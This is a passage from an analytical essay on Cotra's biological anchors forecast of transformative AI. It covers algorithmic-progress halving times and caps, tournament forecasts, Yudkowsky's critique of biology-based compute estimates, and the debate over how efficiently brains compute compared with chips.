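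Cotra accounts for breakthroughs by lowering the 10% probability she had set aside for requirements larger than any of her hypotheses predicts. In her spreadsheet, this case no longer rules out transformative AI for the whole century. Its probability falls from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100, and she divides the difference among the six hypotheses in proportion to their weights. The medium-horizon hypothesis, for instance, rises from 30% to about 32%.

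Breakthroughs have little effect on the forecast. They change it by seven percentage points over 75 years, and they matter only if every known approach would have failed. If a discovery suddenly cut the computation needed for a workable approach by a factor of a thousand, the calculation would include it only as part of the average that the halving time represents.

### Where the halving time came from

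Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained six leading image classifiers, published between 2012 and 2019, until each was as accurate as AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and compared the compute each one needed. AlexNet was the classifier whose success in 2012 started the boom in neural networks. EfficientNet-B0, the leading model of 2019, needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet had. That is about five and a half halvings in seven years, and the best fit to all six models gives a halving time of about 16 months.

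Hernandez and Brown also looked at software for mixed integer programming, which solves planning problems where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to put on each route. On fixed hardware, the time the best commercial packages took to solve a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, a speedup of several hundred thousand times over the 21 years. These data cover a period three times as long as the data for image classifiers, but the task has little to do with training neural networks.

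OpenAI also found much faster progress on other tasks. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* reports that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, overtook an older translation system after three years with 61 times less training compute. AlphaZero matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, after one year with 8 times less. The compute needed therefore halved about every six months for translation and every four months for Go. Each figure compares a newer system with an older one over a short period, which is weak evidence for a rate that has to hold for decades. Still, translation is closer than image classification to what a transformative model would have to do, and progress on it had been more than twice as fast.

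The only other systematic measurement Cotra knew of was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Cotra did not examine it in detail, because most of it predates the boom in neural networks and concerns other kinds of software, and because its results are hard to convert into the compute needed for a fixed task. She relied instead on her adviser Paul Christiano, who knew the results and thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

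### Why Cotra chose a slower rate

These sources suggest a halving time of one to three years for most tasks. Cotra chose 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis, because she thought the measurements might overstate how fast the requirement for a transformative model would fall. Image classification is a narrow task with a simple score, and large groups of researchers were working directly to improve that score. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could not work directly on reducing the computation it required. That requirement could fall only if efficiency gains on other models, such as image classifiers and language models, carried over.

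A transformative model might also need several partly independent skills, such as vision, language and motor control. If each of these three takes a third of the training compute, a discovery that halves the compute needed to learn vision reduces the total by only a sixth.

There is also a reason to adjust in the other direction. Hernandez and Brown measured how much less computation new methods needed to repeat an old result. Their method leaves out discoveries that let a model do something no earlier model could do, and those may matter most for transformative AI.

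Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" about the size of the adjustment, and she expected some readers to prefer a faster rate. In the passage that Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she also says she had thought less about algorithmic progress than about the other main parts of her forecast: the 2020 requirement, the price of compute and how much companies would spend on it.

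How far the requirement falls depends heavily on the assumed halving time. If nothing limits the total reduction, the requirement falls over 20 years by a factor of about 33,000 with a halving time of 16 months, about 1,000 with 2 years, and only about 50 with 3.5 years. Later estimates for language models, several of which appear in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), put the halving time at six to eight months.

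### The caps

Cotra gives each hypothesis its own halving time and its own cap:

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP in 2020 | Halving time | Largest total reduction | Median FLOP by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100 times | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100 times | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000 times | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000 times | 3 × 10³¹ |
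| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000 times | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000 times | 10³⁶ |

(The short-horizon figure for 2100 is about three times higher than a hundredfold reduction would give, probably because of rounding.)

Cotra assumes that a harder technical problem leaves more room for improvement, so the highest requirements fall fastest and furthest. This narrows the range of the hypotheses' medians from 13 orders of magnitude in 2020 to 10 in 2100. Under the lifetime hypothesis, which has the lowest requirement, learning is already very efficient, so she allows it the least progress. Its median in 2100 is still a hundred times the computation that a brain performs in 32 years. In the median case under all six hypotheses, then, researchers have not matched the efficiency of human learning by 2100.

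The medium-horizon hypothesis shows how much difference a cap can make. With a halving time of 2.5 years, which is near the middle of Cotra's range, there are 12 halvings in 30 years. Without a cap, the median requirement would become

3 × 10³⁴ FLOP ÷ 2¹² ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

But the cap limits the reduction to a factor of 1,000, so the requirement cannot fall below 3 × 10³¹. With Cotra's actual halving time for this hypothesis, 2 years, the requirement would reach the cap after 20 years. Without the cap, it would fall to about 9 × 10²⁹ after 30 years. If the rate of progress stayed constant until the cap, every hypothesis would reach its cap within 20 to 33 years, so for most of the century the caps matter more than the halving times.

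The caps also look low next to her own evidence, since the mixed integer programming software improved by a larger factor in 21 years than she allows for any hypothesis by 2100. Algorithms for narrow tasks may well improve faster, as she argues. That is a reason to expect slower progress toward a transformative model, but it doesn't obviously imply that progress will stop after a factor of 100 or 1,000. By comparison, she lets the price of a FLOP fall by a factor of about two million by 2100.

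Even so, a factor of 1,000 is small compared with the disagreement over the 2020 requirement. Switching from the medium-horizon hypothesis to the long-horizon one raises the median by a factor of about 3,000. Under the medium-horizon cap, even a century of algorithmic progress could not offset that increase.

Cotra gives the 2020 requirement as a probability distribution 22 orders of magnitude wide, but she gives each halving time as a single number. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that this makes the forecast overconfident. If the halving time could be anywhere from one to four years, the requirement in 2050 is considerably more uncertain than the requirement in 2020, and her method doesn't reflect this.

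### What the tournament forecasters expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a partial comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was how much more efficiently researchers would be able to train an ImageNet classifier, compared with AlexNet, by the end of 2024 and 2030. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) calculated that the superforecasters' median answers imply that the computation required halves every 1.6 years, which is faster than any of Cotra's rates.

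The two forecasts disagree less than their rates suggest. The superforecasters were predicting progress on a narrow task over six years, while Cotra was predicting progress toward transformative AI over 75 years and deliberately chose a slower rate for it. Hernandez and Brown had measured a halving time of about 1.3 years on ImageNet itself, so the superforecasters expected progress to slow a little. Their answers are compatible with Cotra's reading of past progress, but they don't test whether she was right to use a slower rate for transformative AI.

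Hadshar also tried lengthening the 1.6 years to allow for the difference between the two tasks, but this had little effect on the output of Cotra's model. This is partly because Hadshar left the caps unchanged, so a faster rate brings the savings forward without making them larger. At 1.6 years, the medium-horizon requirement would reach its cap after 16 years instead of 20. The superforecasters differed from Cotra much more over the price of compute and how much companies would spend on it. Nobody asked them about the 2020 requirement, so their forecasts don't test the biological part of her estimate.

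### Methods that nobody has thought of yet

A halving time describes improvements to methods that researchers already have. Transformative AI might instead come from a paradigm shift, meaning a different way of turning computation into intelligence. Cotra replies that her estimate can still give a useful median, because by the time someone can afford a known route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly have taken "that route or any cheaper route."

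Suppose the known route to transformative AI takes 3 × 10³¹ FLOP and a company can now afford that much. The company can take that route if nobody has found a better method. If someone has found one that takes only 10²⁷ FLOP, transformative AI has probably arrived already. The known route's compute requirement is informative in both cases, even though nobody takes that route in the second.

Cotra applies this argument to an AI paradigm unrelated to present machine learning, and to a transformation that comes from many technologies working together. She also interprets each of her hypotheses broadly. The training runs she describes are illustrations, and she assumes that there are many unknown ways to solve a transformative task, all about equally difficult.

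By this argument alone, her probabilities are too low, because she calculated when one route becomes affordable and there may be many others. She accepted this but thought that other simplifications had the opposite effect. A company with enough compute might still lack the right data, or need years for safety testing and regulatory approval. She expected such obstacles to matter most in the near term and new methods to matter most in the long term, which would make her model's probability of transformative AI by 2025 too high and its probability by 2075 too low. She treated the result as a rough central estimate, though some of her technical advisers still thought the probabilities were too low. She told Filan that the uncertainty about these adjustments was considerable, but probably smaller than the uncertainty within the model.

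This balancing works better for arrival dates than for compute. Missing data or slow regulators can delay a transformative model without increasing the FLOP needed to train it, whereas a more efficient method reduces the FLOP directly. If the known route would work at all, Cotra's argument about more efficient routes is a reason to think her median overstates the compute that the first transformative model will use.

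## Yudkowsky's argument that biology sets no anchor

Cotra adjusts her estimate to account for methods that nobody has thought of yet, but Yudkowsky sees them as a reason to discard it. He argues that the amount of computation AGI will require depends mainly on what its builders know and can't be derived from biology.

Yudkowsky makes this case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* through a dialogue in which he argues with "Moravec" in 1988, "Somebody on the Internet" in about 2006 and "OpenPhil" in 2020. He wrote all three characters' lines, and OpenPhil's answers are his guesses at what Cotra and her colleagues would say. Another character, Humbali, makes bad arguments for intellectual humility, and Yudkowsky assures OpenPhil that he does not mean Humbali to represent it. When OpenPhil insists that its model fits the history of AI very well, Yudkowsky asks how, but instead of an answer he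 inserts a note that he cannot predict what they will say. Readers therefore can't judge Cotra's report by how well OpenPhil defends it, though Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the characters.

### Hardware, knowledge and the link between them

Builders can make AGI once the hardware available to them reaches the amount they need. In symbols (Yudkowsky uses words), that happens when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

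H(t) is the computing power available at time t. K(t) is what people know by then about cognition and algorithms. R gives the computing power required at each level of knowledge.

Forecasters have good graphs of H but none of K, and they know almost nothing about R. Yudkowsky thinks that obvious substitutes for a graph of K, such as the number of scientific papers, are silly. He compares Moravec, who used hardware trends and his study of the retina, to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

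Yudkowsky argues that the computation needed to build AGI could vary enormously with what its builders know. People who knew nothing about minds but had an unlimited computer could run an evolutionary tournament among programs until intelligent ones appeared. He thinks people with a textbook from the far future could build AI on a 1995 home computer, which was far slower than even Moravec's estimate of the brain. This second claim is an intuition, since the textbook is imaginary, but he supports it with arguments that brains compute inefficiently.

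Cotra accepts more of this than the dialogue suggests. In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, she defined the compute that a task requires in a given year. She imagines giving a team of good researchers, about as large as the one behind DeepMind's AlphaGo, a budget and two to five years to write a program that does the task. The team can buy as much compute as its budget allows at that year's prices, and the requirement is the amount it would buy with the smallest sufficient budget. The team can use only ideas that already exist or that it could develop in a few years, so Cotra's requirement also depends on what is known at the time. She and Yudkowsky disagree about whether anyone can estimate R for the knowledge of 2020 before someone builds an AGI.

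Yudkowsky's best evidence that nobody can is that past forecasters did not know which quantity to estimate. Moravec left out training compute in 1988, which was reasonable because AI researchers at the time mostly wrote a program and ran it. A chess program searched through possible moves, and preparing it took at most some trial runs to adjust the values assigned to pieces such as knights and bishops. Yudkowsky himself expected in 1999 that an AGI would have to learn a great deal, but while it was thinking, without a separate training phase. Even in 2007, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the predictions of 107 models. Its makers did not train one much larger model because there was no standard way to use far more compute to get better results. Someone who tried to calculate the training compute for AGI in 2006 would have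 had no suitable training method on which to base the calculation.

This history shows that a change of method can make an earlier calculation irrelevant. It is weaker evidence about 2020, when researchers did have a method that kept improving with more compute. Yudkowsky acknowledges the difference but regards it as recent, and he doubts that the first method with this property is the most efficient one.

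Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, defended the attention that forecasters give to hardware. He pointed out that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while human labor in AI had grown by only a few, and that some software progress came from having more hardware to experiment with. If he is right, knowledge partly follows hardware, so growth in hardware is a rough guide to growth in knowledge and would help a forecaster estimate how fast the compute requirement for AGI falls. The forecaster would still need a starting estimate of that requirement, for which Cotra relies on biology.

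### A known trend and an unknown threshold

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science. In the joke, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if aliens confirmed that this was exactly true, people would know that the danger was growing but not when it would become acute, because nobody knows what the minimum IQ is today.

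Someone could guess that destroying the world takes an IQ of 200 today. If the cleverest people have an IQ of 190, the threshold has to drop by ten points, which takes 15 years. The trend and the arithmetic are correct, but the date is worthless because the 200 is made up. A threshold of 230 would give 60 years, and one of 191 would give 18 months. The 2020 requirement in Cotra's forecast corresponds to the 200.

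Yudkowsky argues that although brains exist and are generally intelligent, biology supplies only one data point, and not a very useful one. It shows how much computation was involved when natural selection happened to produce a general intelligence. Natural selection has no foresight and works by preserving random mutations that turn out to help. Engineers work so differently that they might need much less computation than a brain uses, or much more. He also sees no reason to consider those two possibilities equally likely, as a forecast does if it puts its median at the brain's figure. He thinks the brain can't provide a base rate for AGI, because a base rate has to come from similar cases, and the two are no more similar in the computation they use than in the power they consume.

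The Moravec character has a good answer, which is that natural selection is stupid, so engineers with as much computation as a brain should not find it very hard to arrange that computation into a mind. Yudkowsky says that by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching a spider's vision and agility. That was a fair point about 1988, but it has less force against Cotra, who roughly compared the models of 2020 with animals.

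In the comments on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Adam Shimi restated Yudkowsky's premise that natural selection and human research search the space of possible minds along different paths. On this view, anyone who uses the computation one search required to predict what the other will require has to show that the paths are connected. Another commenter thought the paths were obviously connected, because AI researchers know about brains and borrow from them, as DeepMind did openly. Shimi answered that studying a brain for ideas is nothing like evolving one. Both points seem right. Borrowing from the brain is some reason to expect a machine to need a similar amount of compute to run, but hardly any reason to expect researchers to use as much computation in their search as evolution did.

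### Why the requirement should fall

Yudkowsky writes that knowledge is "a ratchet that usually only turns one way." If R is the computation used by the most efficient known method that works, a discovery can lower R but can't raise it, because the older methods remain available. Researchers also look for more efficient methods on purpose, since finding one can get them results sooner. So even without knowing what anyone will discover, we can predict that today's figure will turn out to be too high.

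Yudkowsky gives the example of an estimate, which he attributes to Somebody on the Internet, that evolution used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain, though he remembers only that the exponent was forty-something. He says he dismissed the figure at the time as absurdly high, although he had not foreseen that gradient descent would succeed. He argues that rerunning evolution appealed to people because it required no idea of how to design a mind, and that almost anything they learned about designing minds would reduce the computation AGI requires below that figure. A forecaster who put the median at 10⁴³ was therefore making a predictable mistake.

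Yudkowsky concludes that the figures for brains and evolution should not even be the center of a wide distribution. Evolution produced brains without any knowledge of how to design minds, and nobody knows how to convert the figures into a requirement for people who have some of that knowledge.

### Why wide error bars do not help

Cotra used six hypotheses, and her distribution spans 22 orders of magnitude. When the OpenPhil character defends the estimate as cautious for reasons like these, Yudkowsky returns to his mad scientist example. He argues that the result would still be nonsense if someone found five ways to estimate the IQ of the cleverest people and three ways to estimate the IQ needed to destroy the world, put wide error bars on all of them and combined them.

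Averaging measurements works when each one measures the right thing and their errors are independent, because the errors tend to cancel out. It can't remove an assumption they all share. One test of whether an estimate is informative is whether the forecaster would probably have got a different number if the truth had been different. Cotra's evolution figure depends on how many nematodes there are and how many synapses each one has. Those numbers would be the same whether AGI took 10²⁵ FLOP or 10⁴⁵. Unless something connects them to what engineers need, learning them should not change anyone's beliefs about the requirement. But a person who centers a wide distribution on the biological figure has changed those beliefs by treating amounts near it as the most likely.

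Alexander gives an example of a wrong starting quantity in *Biological Anchors*. A scientist in Victorian Britain wants to predict when people will build spaceships. The Moon travels through space, so he calculates when ships will be as large as the Moon. He thinks the Moon is 350,000 meters wide, the largest ship of 1858 is about 200 meters long, and ships double in length every 18 years, so he predicts the first spaceship after 10.8 doublings, in 2052. The Moon is really about ten times as wide as he thinks, but correcting this only moves his date by 60 years and makes his method no better. Error bars of a century on each side of 2052 would include 1961, when the first person reached space, but only by luck.

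Alexander points out that the analogy is unfair to Cotra in one respect. A longer ship is no substitute for a rocket, but compute can to some extent substitute for knowledge. Someone who has no idea how to design a mind could in principle rerun evolution, and someone who knows no Go strategy could search through every possible game. But nobody knows how much compute makes up for a given lack of knowledge, which is the function R again.

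Yudkowsky argues that a wide distribution is not always a modest one, in reply to Humbali's view that it is modest to fall back on Cotra's distribution if one has nothing better. A forecast with a median of 50,000 years until AGI is much wider than Cotra's, but it implies about a 99% chance that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which is a bold claim. Likewise, Cotra needs good reasons for giving the lifetime hypothesis only 5% and for ruling out every requirement below 10²³ FLOP, however wide the rest of her compute distribution is.

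### One mistake made three times

Yudkowsky argues that three successive forecasts all wrongly assumed that a quantity from biology could stand in for the computation AI builders would need, regardless of what those builders knew. In his account, Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a brain. Somebody on the Internet noticed that this leaves out the computation needed to produce a brain, and counted the computation in evolution instead. OpenPhil then replaced evolution with the training of a brain-sized network. Each later forecaster corrected the most visible error in the previous estimate and expected the method to work from then on.

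Yudkowsky does not think past failures settle the matter, because an argument sometimes has only one flaw and deserves to be reconsidered once that flaw is corrected. But he argues that the flaw he has in mind remains after both corrections.

The complaint best fits Cotra's lifetime and evolution hypotheses, which together have only 15% of the weight. The short-, medium- and long-horizon hypotheses, which have 65%, combine the brain estimate with measurements of how much data real neural networks need. Those measurements were part of what AI builders knew in 2020, so Cotra ignored less of the available knowledge than her predecessors did. She still assumed that a network of about the brain's size would be enough, and Yudkowsky doubts that the networks of 2020 would have reached human level at any size.

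There is also less evidence of failure than the essay's subtitle, *The Trick That Never Works*, implies. Moravec actually forecast humanlike machines for 2028, and when Yudkowsky wrote, there was no AGI whose compute could be compared with the estimates. One commenter objected that anyone who says a forecasting method never works should compare it with another method. Karnofsky thought even a forecast of 2010 to 2020, made in 1988, looked impressive. He expected transformative AI in about 2060, and most people in 1988 did not expect it at all. The history usefully illustrates how the mistake might recur, but Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on his premises.

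### A spectrum between two bad anchors

Yudkowsky offers people who insist on starting from biology a method he considers less bad. It places the computation required for AGI somewhere between the amount needed to evolve brains from nothing and the amount needed for a single brain, depending on what people know. In 1960, the method needing the least computation to get AGI out of an unlimited computer might have been an evolutionary tournament that took 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent finds good programs much more efficiently, and he says it has lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. Later discoveries should lower it further.

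Ten orders of magnitude below 10⁴³ is 10³³ FLOP, about 30 times less than Cotra's median for the medium-horizon hypothesis. Her short-horizon median is ten orders of magnitude below her evolution median, the medium-horizon median is between six and seven below it, and the long-horizon median is only three below it, so the size of the move depends on the horizon. The lower end of the spectrum is harder to place because Yudkowsky describes it as the computation needed to run a brain, which is a rate and not a total. Alexander interprets it as the computation in a human childhood. If the lower end is the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra calculated for one lifetime, gradient descent has covered about half the distance.

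Yudkowsky concedes a good deal by offering the spectrum, because if the requirement lies between the two biological figures and moves from one toward the other, the figures are at least loosely informative. He also can't say how far gradient descent has moved the requirement without an estimate of the computation needed to train a brain-sized network, and he uses the estimate he rejects.

Yudkowsky does not see this as giving up his position. He calls the spectrum a clever argument that gives a slightly better answer to people who will keep making the mistake anyway. He still uses the textbook from the future to judge how far progress can go, so he does not regard the computation of one brain as a minimum. He also advises against using the spectrum to predict dates, partly because some researchers may already know of an unpublished method that needs less computation.

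Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, objected that Cotra's report already contains the spectrum, with her lifetime and evolution hypotheses at the two ends and the other four in between. That is true, but the compute requirement changes much less in her model than Yudkowsky expects. Under the medium-horizon hypothesis, it can fall by at most a factor of 1,000 by 2100, whereas in Yudkowsky's account a single change of method made a difference of ten orders of magnitude.

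### Three claims with different premises

Toward the end of the dialogue, OpenPhil asks how Yudkowsky can call the estimate useless and also know that it is too high. He admits that the objection is partly fair and revises his position. He now says that the biological estimate would tell people very little on its own terms, and that his own model of AI leads him to think the forecast is too late. Readers tend to confuse these two claims with a third, that AGI will come from a different method than the one Cotra describes. The three claims depend on different premises, and any one of them could be true if the others were false.

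Yudkowsky argues that three decades is long enough for some big paradigm shifts in a field that so many people work on. He expects AGI to come from a new method if it arrives in 2040, but he allows that it might come from familiar methods if it arrives in 2025. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky points out that Cotra explicitly allowed for other routes. He also thinks it is odd to be confident of a new paradigm by 2040, because deep learning had produced most of the past decade's breakthroughs and neural networks had been a leading contender for most of the history of AI. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concludes that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had happened by early 2026. He adds that Yudkowsky's case for an early arrival did not depend on one, since deep learning might succeed sooner than Cotra thought.

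The ratchet alone does not show that Cotra's figures are too high. It implies that AGI will take less compute when someone builds it than it would have taken in 2020, but Cotra already assumes that the requirement falls. Yudkowsky has to show that the 2020 requirement was lower than she estimated, or that it will fall faster than she allows. Arguing from the ratchet also requires that her method work with roughly the compute she estimates. If it would not work at all, any method that did work in 2020 might have needed more compute than her median estimate. Yudkowsky suspects that her method would not work, so he can't also use it as an upper limit from which the requirement falls.

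The ratchet applies only once a working method exists, and in 1988 nobody had one that ran on Moravec's 10¹³ operations per second. Someone who applied it to his figure anyway would have expected AGI to need even less compute, but the method that later succeeded took far more than Moravec had in mind. Alexander notes that the next one might take more again. Yudkowsky thinks this unlikely. Deep learning already uses brute force in place of much of the knowledge that builders would otherwise need, so he expects AGI to rely on more knowledge and less compute, which is a reasonable guess but does not follow from his premises.

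The claim that the estimate is uninformative requires only that the compute needed for AGI depends heavily on knowledge, that nobody knows how, and that biology is too different from AI to show how. It doesn't depend on whether the estimate is too high or too low, or on what the next paradigm will be. The same argument applies to estimates that aren't based on biology. Kokotajlo said that when he used Cotra's model, he left out her six hypotheses and entered his own probabilities for each amount of compute. Shimi replied that this does not avoid the problem, because Kokotajlo still needs evidence about how much compute AGI takes.

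In its strictest form, this claim is probably too strong. Karnofsky thinks it is reasonable to reject 10⁴³ as a median but not to call it irrelevant, since people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. If so, the figure is some evidence that AGI won't require more computation than that, though not of how much less it might require. He wrote in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it very useful.

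Yudkowsky has not changed his mind. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he described Open Philanthropy's beliefs about AI timelines as bad and invalidly arrived at. A researcher who replied considered biological anchors a bad way to predict timelines, but better than any other that people have tried. The researcher said the premise most in need of support was that the gap between natural and artificial designs is about the same in different fields at any given time. The anchors depend on this premise because they use engineers' achievements with things like cameras or solar panels as a guide to what they will achieve with minds. The evidence for it was an eight-page document, which the researcher considered very small and fragile support. He wanted a clear rule for choosing what to compare, more examples, and the same comparison for earlier dates such as 1950 and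 2000.

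## Whether brains and machines use computation alike enough to compare

Cotra's estimates depend on the ratio of the computation a machine needs to the computation a brain uses for the same work. She puts this ratio at about 10, give or take a factor of a thousand. Everyone in the dispute accepts that brains and chips work differently, but they disagree about whether the differences make the ratio uncertain or leave it completely unknown. If the ratio is probably between 0.01 and 10,000, and the brain uses an estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then a machine probably needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That range is wide but still rules out a great deal. If the ratio could just as easily be a trillion or a trillionth, the brain estimate doesn't usefully constrain what a machine needs.

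### The 20-watt argument

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky asks whether an AGI should therefore run on 20 watts too, and whether it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. His imaginary opponent agrees that this reasoning is absurd. Yudkowsky replies that the argument from computation has the same form, because it also relies on the premise that a machine will need about as much of a resource as a brain consumes. If that premise were true in general, it would be true for energy.

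Yudkowsky argues that AGI will use computation in a completely different way from brains, just as computers use energy in a completely different way. People readily see the difference in energy use because they know the details. The body turns food into ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, and neurons use it to pump ions across their membranes, while a chip's transistors switch an electric current. Nobody knows in similar detail how a brain turns computation into thought, or how the first AGI will, and Yudkowsky writes that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock." He thinks anyone who learned those details would find differences just as large, so people should discount the comparison now.

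Figures that Christiano collected show how badly a power anchor would have done. In 2000, a Celeron processor performed about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP/s on 20 watts. Matching Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain would have taken two million of them, drawing 40 million watts, or two million times the brain's power. Christiano puts the later V100 graphics chip at about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on 300 watts. Twenty of those would have been enough, drawing 6,000 watts, or 300 times the brain's power. The power needed fell by a factor of nearly 7,000 because chips had improved, though the brain had not changed. Yudkowsky expects the compute requirement to fall likewise, as people learn to get more intelligence out of each FLOP.

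Anyone can correct a power anchor, though, because manufacturers publish how many FLOP/s a chip performs per watt. There is no such figure for intelligence per FLOP. The 20-watt argument therefore shows that a comparison of resources is useless without a conversion rate, but not that the rate for computation is anywhere near as extreme as the rate for power was in 2000.

### When a resource makes a good anchor

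Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a power anchor if power had the properties he thinks compute has. People would need a way to measure the power that goes into useful computation, leaving out obvious waste. AI would have to perform systematically better as this power increased. Machines would have to be coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power around when they began to succeed at vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers had never managed to reduce to rules. They would also have to have shown insect-like abilities when using about as much power as an insect's brain. Finally, there would have to be no better measure. Karnofsky thinks compute is a better one, since the main use of extra power is to do more computation.

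Compute clearly has one of these properties, because neural networks perform better with more of it, as Yudkowsky grants. He contrasts them with support vector machines, an older method for classifying data, which could not keep improving with more compute. Using more power does not by itself improve performance, since an inefficient chip uses more power and performs no better.

The timing fits less well than it seems to, because machines became good at classifying images in the 2010s, long before networks were anywhere near the size of a brain. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, reports in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the best networks of 2021 included the right label among their top five guesses for about 99% of ImageNet photographs, while trained people manage up to 95%. An image classifier such as ResNet-152 needs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture, which is 100,000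 times less than the central estimate of the computation a brain does in a second.

Useful computation is also hard to separate from waste. Programmers can count a model's FLOP exactly, but they can't tell how many contribute to the answer. Cotra mentions GShard, a model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each input, which suggests that ordinary networks do a lot of unnecessary arithmetic. Similarly, a commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that nobody knows how much of the brain's computation is necessary for cognition.

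The comparison with insects is the weakest part of the case because GPT-3 and bees have different abilities, such as writing essays and flying to flowers, and nobody has a scale for ranking one against the other.

Compute may not be the best measure for comparing brains and machines. Cannell calculates that one graphics chip of 2021 performed roughly as many operations per second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a brain-sized network. Storing the network would take about 1,000 chips, which could run about 1,000 copies of it at once. If he is right, memory was the scarcer resource, and anyone comparing only FLOP/s would have thought a single chip was nearly enough to run the network.

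Compute is still a much better anchor than power. Karnofsky adds that researchers are more likely to match the brain's use of computation, which depends on software, than its use of power, which depends on hardware. That is plausible, but Cotra's ratio depends on how closely they will match the brain's use of computation, and Karnofsky offers no measurement of this.

### Why a machine might need fewer operations

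Yudkowsky is confident that people who knew what they were doing could match a human mind with fewer FLOP/s than the brain puts to good use, partly because brains are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything a brain does as quickly as it recognizes something takes at most about 100 sequential steps. Brains compensate by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform about a billion sequential steps a second. It can also do parallel work one part at a time, but a slow parallel machine often can't imitate a long sequence.

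Limiting a computation to fewer steps can greatly increase the number of operations it needs. For example, a computer that can take 20 steps can find a number in a sorted list of a million entries with 20 comparisons. At each step, it checks the middle of the remaining entries and discards the half that can't contain the number. A machine limited to two steps needs about 2,000 comparisons, 1,000 at once to find the right block of a thousand entries and another 1,000 at once to search that block. With a single step, it has to compare all million entries at once. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* gave a similar example, in which a program that has to calculate a sine in two clock cycles needs a giant table of stored answers, but one with 200 cycles needs almost no stored data.

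A hundred sequential steps is plenty for searching a list, however. The brain has this disadvantage only on tasks where the most efficient method takes more steps than that, and nobody knows how much of general intelligence consists of such tasks. Present neural networks also do most of their arithmetic in parallel, so they make little use of the chip's speed at sequential steps.

Cannell thinks parallel designs are better anyway, because a processor that does one thing at a time spends most of its time waiting for data from distant memory. He adds that people recognize objects in roughly a dozen to a hundred steps, which he considers close to the minimum. But as the list example shows, a design can save steps by using more operations. A brain that takes very few steps might use far more FLOP than it would need if it were faster.

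Yudkowsky similarly argues that, because synapses are noisy, a brain would need more synapses to add two 16-bit numbers reliably than a chip needs transistors to add them exactly. Cannell concedes that brains are inefficient at tasks like multiplying large numbers. But he cites evidence that neural networks learn well without exact arithmetic, using 5 to 8 bits per parameter, which is close to the roughly 5 bits measured in synapses. He also estimates that digital circuits only begin to beat noisy analog ones at about 8 bits. Higher precision may therefore save a machine a lot of computation on tasks like accounting, but little or none on tasks like recognizing a face.

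### The dispute about energy

Yudkowsky's most specific claim, and the most criticized, is that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Carlsmith used this limit to set his upper bound on the brain's computation. Yudkowsky attributes the inefficiency to neurons having to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fiber before they can fire again. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, which is more than 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. Neurons evolved later, and the brain's capacity for general intelligence evolved much later still. He therefore expects evolution to have left a great deal of waste in the brain's algorithms as well.

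Cannell thinks the figure of half a million is badly wrong. He argues that the minimum energy is enough only if the machine can tolerate the bit being wrong half the time, and that reliable switching takes about fifty times as much. A synapse also does something closer to a multiplication than to flipping a switch, and sending signals along wires takes energy too. Allowing for all this, he concludes that a device of the brain's size could be at most about ten times more efficient than the brain.

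*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, argues that these energy requirements come from current engineering and not from the laws of physics. In principle, a machine can recover the extra energy it uses to make a bit reliable. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers with nearly 20,000 times less energy than Cannell allows. Moving information need not use energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. The physicist Jess Riedel also thinks it very unlikely that the brain is near the Landauer limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). He notes that living things sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate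 about five bits. Yudkowsky seems to be right that the brain is far from the ultimate limit, though Cannell may be right about the machines people could build in the near future.

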